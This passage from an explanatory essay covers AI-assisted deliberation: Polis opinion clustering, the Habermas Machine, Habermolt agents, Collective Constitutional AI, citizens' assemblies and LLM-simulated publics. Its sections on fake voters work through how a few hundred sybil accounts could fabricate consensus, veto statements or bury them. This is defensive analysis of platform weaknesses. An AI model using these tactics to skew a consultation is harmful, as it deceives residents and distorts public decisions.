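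The groups depend partly on the software. Polis always sorts residents into at least two groups, even when they broadly agree. It also starts each new calculation from the previous result, so the order of the votes can affect the outcome. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations and was higher in 33. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, points out that principal component analysis isn't designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that some people may be placed in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

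A headline such as "residents fall into three camps" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The statements that divide people are still a good starting point for discussion. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), the Taiwanese project vTaiwan used them this way in its consultation on AI regulation. Its Polis report showed five opinion groups, the most the software can report.

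### How fake voters could build a bridge

Polis normally recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies can vote again as a new person, though an organiser can add a login. Except in very small conversations, the grouping mostly includes people who have cast at least seven votes, so adding a fake voter to it takes little more than seven clicks. Gelauff excluded two conversations over concerns about vote integrity, but carefully faked votes could have gone unnoticed in others.

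Suppose 600 real residents vote on the car ban and Polis divides them into 300 supporters and 300 opponents. A construction company wants the city to build a new car park, which appeals to most opponents of the ban but few supporters. The company creates 300 fake accounts that all agree with the car park but otherwise vote like typical supporters, so Polis places them in the supporters' group. A simple bridging score multiplies the share of one group that agrees by the share of the other.

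| Statement | Supporters' group | Opponents' group | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt disabled residents | 70% agree | 70% agree | 0.49 |
| Build a car park, real votes only | 20% agree | 80% agree | 0.16 |
| Build a car park, with 300 fakes | 60% agree | 80% agree | 0.48 |

The car park now looks almost as unifying as the exemption, although four out of five real supporters of the ban didn't agree with the car park. The company could get a bare majority in the supporters' group with 181 fakes. If that group had only 50 real members and 10 of them liked the car park, 31 fakes would be enough. Bridging scores protect small groups from being outvoted, but this also means that a few fakes posing as members of a small group can sway the score.

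Fake voters can also form their own group. If 120 accounts cast identical votes that differ from everyone else's, they will sit at a single point on the map, and the software may report them as a third group. If they all disagree with the exemption, its score falls from 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) to zero (0.7 × 0.7 × 0). One sixth of the participants would then have vetoed a statement that 70% of real residents in each camp support.

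A few early fakes may be enough to hide a statement. Polis shows some statements more often than others, using a weight that includes the square of

(agreements + 1)/(votes + 2).

After ten votes, this weighting makes a statement that everyone agreed with 121 times as likely to appear next as an otherwise equal statement that everyone disagreed with. In conversations with many statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of them. Ten fake voters who reached the request for an exemption first could therefore keep most residents from seeing it. A software error switched the weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so conversations from that period were less exposed to this tactic.

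An organiser who can put an upper limit on the contamination rate, *b*, can protect a yes-or-no vote by requiring more than a simple majority. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues on such rules. If all the fakes vote for a change, it also needs half of the genuine voters, so the threshold has to be

*b* + (1 − *b*)/2 = (1 + *b*)/2.

With 200 fakes among 1,200 voters, the threshold is 58.3%, or 700 votes. The rule works only if the fakes' share of voters, *b*, is less than a third. Otherwise, 1 − *b* is not greater than (1 + *b*)/2, and genuine voters who all want a change can't pass it when every fake votes against it. A higher threshold also makes it easier for fakes to block a change.

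### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses participants' written opinions instead of votes on short statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced it in the journal *Science*, with 5,734 participants. They worked in groups of up to five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

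1. Each member wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best drafts, and the members ranked these themselves.
5. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system produced revised versions for another vote.

More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people acting as mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants also rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A round took about 15 minutes, so this is good evidence that the system can help a few people find shared wording, but not that it can settle a long political dispute.

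*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by the system's developers, acknowledges that the system assumes people give their sincere views. One fake member in a group of five provides a fifth of the opinions, and three can control a majority vote. A lone fake member may have more than a fifth of the influence, because the revised statements tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. Combining rankings at least limits exaggeration, since a member who claims to hate a statement can only rank it last.

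To include more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would be used to find agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. If a simple majority decided at each level, an attacker would need six people at a table, six tables in a cluster and six clusters. That takes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 fakes placed at the right tables, less than 22% of the participants. If the organiser assigned the same fakes to tables at random, they would have a majority at only about one table in a hundred, so participants shouldn't be able to choose their table.

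The researcher Volpe objects on legal and philosophical grounds, arguing that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself and that Habermas never made consensus the goal. In practice, a statement that everyone accepts can also be too vague to use. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a shared statement and found that those most representative of participants' views tended to be less specific about what anyone should do.

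Habermolt is a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, then writes opinions and ranks statements in later discussions while the user is away. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, although there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents' opinions began with the same phrase. Agents that share a model's tendencies can thus exaggerate consensus even if every user is real and nobody intends to deceive.

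Users can correct what an agent writes in their name, but only 8 of 91 users whose agents the site hosted had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but treating their silence as approval would be risky. Users can also connect agents they run themselves, so a single operator could enter many unless the site checks who is behind each one.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

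Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a constitution and voted on them on the online platform Polis. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

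The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on principles drawn from public votes without making it less capable, but not that people elsewhere would choose the same principles, which matters for a product used around the world. A false bridge in the car-ban conversation affects one city, while one in a model's constitution could influence its answers to millions of people who never voted.

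An opt-in panel can be "representative", in that its members' reported characteristics match the population's, and still contain bogus respondents. Keeping them out depends on how the organiser finds people.

### Random selection and its price

A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and make recommendations. Suppose a city of 400,000 adults selects 100 of them for an assembly on the car ban. Invented people cannot be selected, because the city draws names or addresses from an official list. A campaign with 2,000 real recruits could dominate an open consultation, but those recruits are 0.5% of the city's adults, so they would get half a seat in the assembly on average.

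This protection is weaker if most people decline the invitation. If every recruit accepts but only 5% of other residents do, the campaign can expect about nine of the 100 seats. Organisers can reduce the problem by paying members, covering childcare and following up with people who don't reply. They can also balance the assembly by age, district and opinion on the ban, though people may lie about their opinions.

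Under this method, a resident with an important objection can't simply turn up. If 1% of adults need an exemption from the ban, there is a 37% chance that an assembly of 100 includes none of them. The method is also hard to scale. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, put the typical size of an assembly at 50 to 200 people, and such events need venues, trained facilitators and payments to participants. They describe the usual choice as meaningful deliberation for a few people or superficial participation for many.

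Organisers can combine open online input with a randomly selected assembly. Austria's climate assembly, which met over six weekends in 2022, received input from five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants. In a similar process on a car ban, anyone could suggest an exemption online, and randomly selected residents would judge it. Fake accounts could still waste the assembly's time or bury a good suggestion, but they couldn't vote on the recommendation.

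### The case for simulated participants

Simulating participants avoids the expense of finding and gathering real ones. A council could try 20 wordings of a question in an afternoon and save its human volunteers for the best two. It could also rerun a discussion with a more talkative member or a stricter moderator, which is impossible with real people because they remember the first discussion. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) adds cases where asking people could expose them to disturbing material or reveal a trade secret.

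Simulations can also give answers for people who rarely respond to surveys. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* gives the example of retired married men in rural Illinois who have no degree and lost a job in the last recession. A pollster might struggle to find ten of them, but a model can simulate their answers immediately, including answers to follow-up questions. However, the harder a group is to survey, the fewer real answers an operator has to check the model against.

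### Two checks before paying for a survey

Neumann and colleagues propose two inexpensive quality checks that can rule out a bad simulation before anyone pays for a large human survey.

The check for logical consistency compares a model's answers for separate groups with its answers for the average person. If the model puts support for the car ban at 40% among men and 60% among women, an average of 70% is inconsistent. A stricter version also requires the averages on every question to imply the same mix of groups. An average of 50% on the ban would imply equal numbers of men and women. If the model then put support for parking fees at 30% among men, 70% among women and 34% on average, that would imply a population that is 90% male, so the two averages would be inconsistent even though each is possible on its own.

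The other check compares the simulation with what informed people expect. Men and women shouldn't differ over whether a circle is round, but they probably will over some claims about abortion. Where expectations are less clear, a small survey can supply them.

Neumann and colleagues had nine models rate how harmful various claims could be to particular groups, answering as men and as women. None passed all the checks. One check required the average rating to be plausible for at least 80% of claims, and on divisive topics only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met it. Older models tended to produce false differences between men and women, while newer ones tended to understate real ones. After one of the older models was fine-tuned on human ratings, it met every expectation about group differences, but its averages became less consistent.

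The newest model in the test was GPT-5-mini, so current models may do better. The checks are still useful for rejecting a simulation, but passing them is weak evidence of accuracy, because a consistent model can still be wrong by the same amount in every group. A model that repeats stereotypes may also match what experts expect, and it would miss the unexpected results that make a survey worth running.

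### Simulated focus groups in politics

Political parties use focus groups, small moderated discussions, to learn how voters think and to test messages. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a party could use simulated focus groups. The conditions depend on the purpose of the group, the damage a wrong answer could do, and how closely the simulation is tied to data about real people.

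| Purpose | Stakes | Minimum the party should use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing messages or scenarios | Internal brainstorming | Personas from a prompt, or personas based on real data |
| Comparing messages or scenarios | Limited, reversible decisions | Personas based on real data, preferably corrected with human answers |
| Comparing messages or scenarios | Advertising, targeting and other high-stakes uses | Personas corrected with human answers, then human groups or experiments before launch |
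| Learning how people form views in discussion | Any | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |

The last row is the strictest because simulated discussions are poor at producing anything unexpected. Models tend towards agreeable, average opinions and can drift out of the role they were given. Novelli also told Karpas (*Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, 2026) that models reproduce outliers badly, and that outliers matter in politics because they can change other people's minds.

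These conditions are reasoned judgments, and nobody seems to have tested whether parties that follow them make better decisions. The results also depend on who runs the simulation. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", where a faction repeats a simulation until it gets the answer it wants. If each run is effectively a coin toss, five runs give a 97% chance of at least one favourable answer. A party could prevent this by recording every run and letting a different team interpret the results.

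Parties that rely on simulations may also lose staff who can tell polite agreement from enthusiasm in a real discussion. Novelli and colleagues would rule out some uses, including optimising disinformation and designing messages to keep targeted groups from voting, no matter how accurate the simulation is. They also say parties should never present simulated findings to outsiders as public opinion. Doing so would be a form of synthetic social proof.

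### An objection that better models could meet

Simulated publics are often inaccurate, particularly on new questions and for some minorities. That is a strong reason not to let them replace participants today. The objection would be much weaker if simulations had predicted the results of good surveys to within a percentage point or two for years, on questions absent from the models' training data.

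Simulations are harder to prove accurate for policy than for polls. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) note that nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government didn't adopt. For marginalised groups, the historical records used to check simulations may reflect discrimination. They therefore want simulations also checked against what communities report about their own lives.

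Even a very accurate model would need regular checks, because opinions change and its estimates may become outdated. A city could probably survey fewer people, but if it stopped surveying altogether, it couldn't tell when the simulation had failed.

### Prediction, consent and participation

The other objection applies even if every prediction is correct. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a shopkeeper would accept the car ban in return for morning deliveries. She still hasn't agreed to it. Nobody asked her, so she had no chance to bargain for more or refuse on principle. Similarly, a perfect election forecast wouldn't entitle the predicted winner to take office without a vote.

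Luo and colleagues distinguish between treating a community as a subject, whose behaviour officials observe and model, and as a participant, who helps decide which questions to ask. They want the people a simulation describes to help design it and to have a formal way to contest its results. Otherwise, they argue, authority moves to the modellers and whoever commissioned them, because most legislators and residents can't question the simulation's assumptions.

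Participants also change their minds. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which people who deliberated learned more about the issue, revised their views and became more willing to accept outcomes they hadn't initially preferred. A prediction of what the shopkeeper thinks today could miss what she would think after hearing from a resident who can't use the bus. A good enough model might predict that change too, in which case this part of the objection would again be about accuracy. But the shopkeeper would have learned nothing and would have no more reason to accept the result.

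Defenders of simulation can reply that representatives already act on predictions of opinion. A councillor who has never met any local shopkeepers guesses what they want, perhaps from a poll or a few letters, and votes accordingly. If a model guesses better, refusing to use it seems unreasonable. This is a good argument for letting councillors consult simulations but a weaker one for replacing participation, because a councillor's authority comes from an election, and residents can lobby the councillor or vote for somebody else. They can't vote out a model, although they can hold the councillor responsible for relying on it.

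A second reply is that most people don't take part anyway. If 100 residents answer a consultation in a city of 400,000, simulating the rest might represent them better than leaving them out. But people who stay silent can still speak next time, and a council that thinks it already knows their views has less reason to invite them. The council could instead use the simulation to work out whose concerns are probably missing, then ask those people.

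Citizens' assemblies are the hardest case for the objection, because they also leave out nearly everyone. When an assembly of 100 makes a recommendation, the 399,900 residents who weren't selected have no more consented to it than they would have to a simulation's. An assembly does give each resident a chance of selection, and its members can question experts, change their minds and explain themselves to their neighbours. These are real advantages, but they make participation a matter of degree, and someone who accepts the assembly can't reject simulations merely because they leave most people out.

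People could also authorise an AI agent to speak for them, as Habermolt's users do. Authorisation provides some of the missing consent, and a right to inspect and withdraw the agent's statements would provide more. It is still unclear how much a person has agreed to if they approved an agent once and never read what it said about the car ban.
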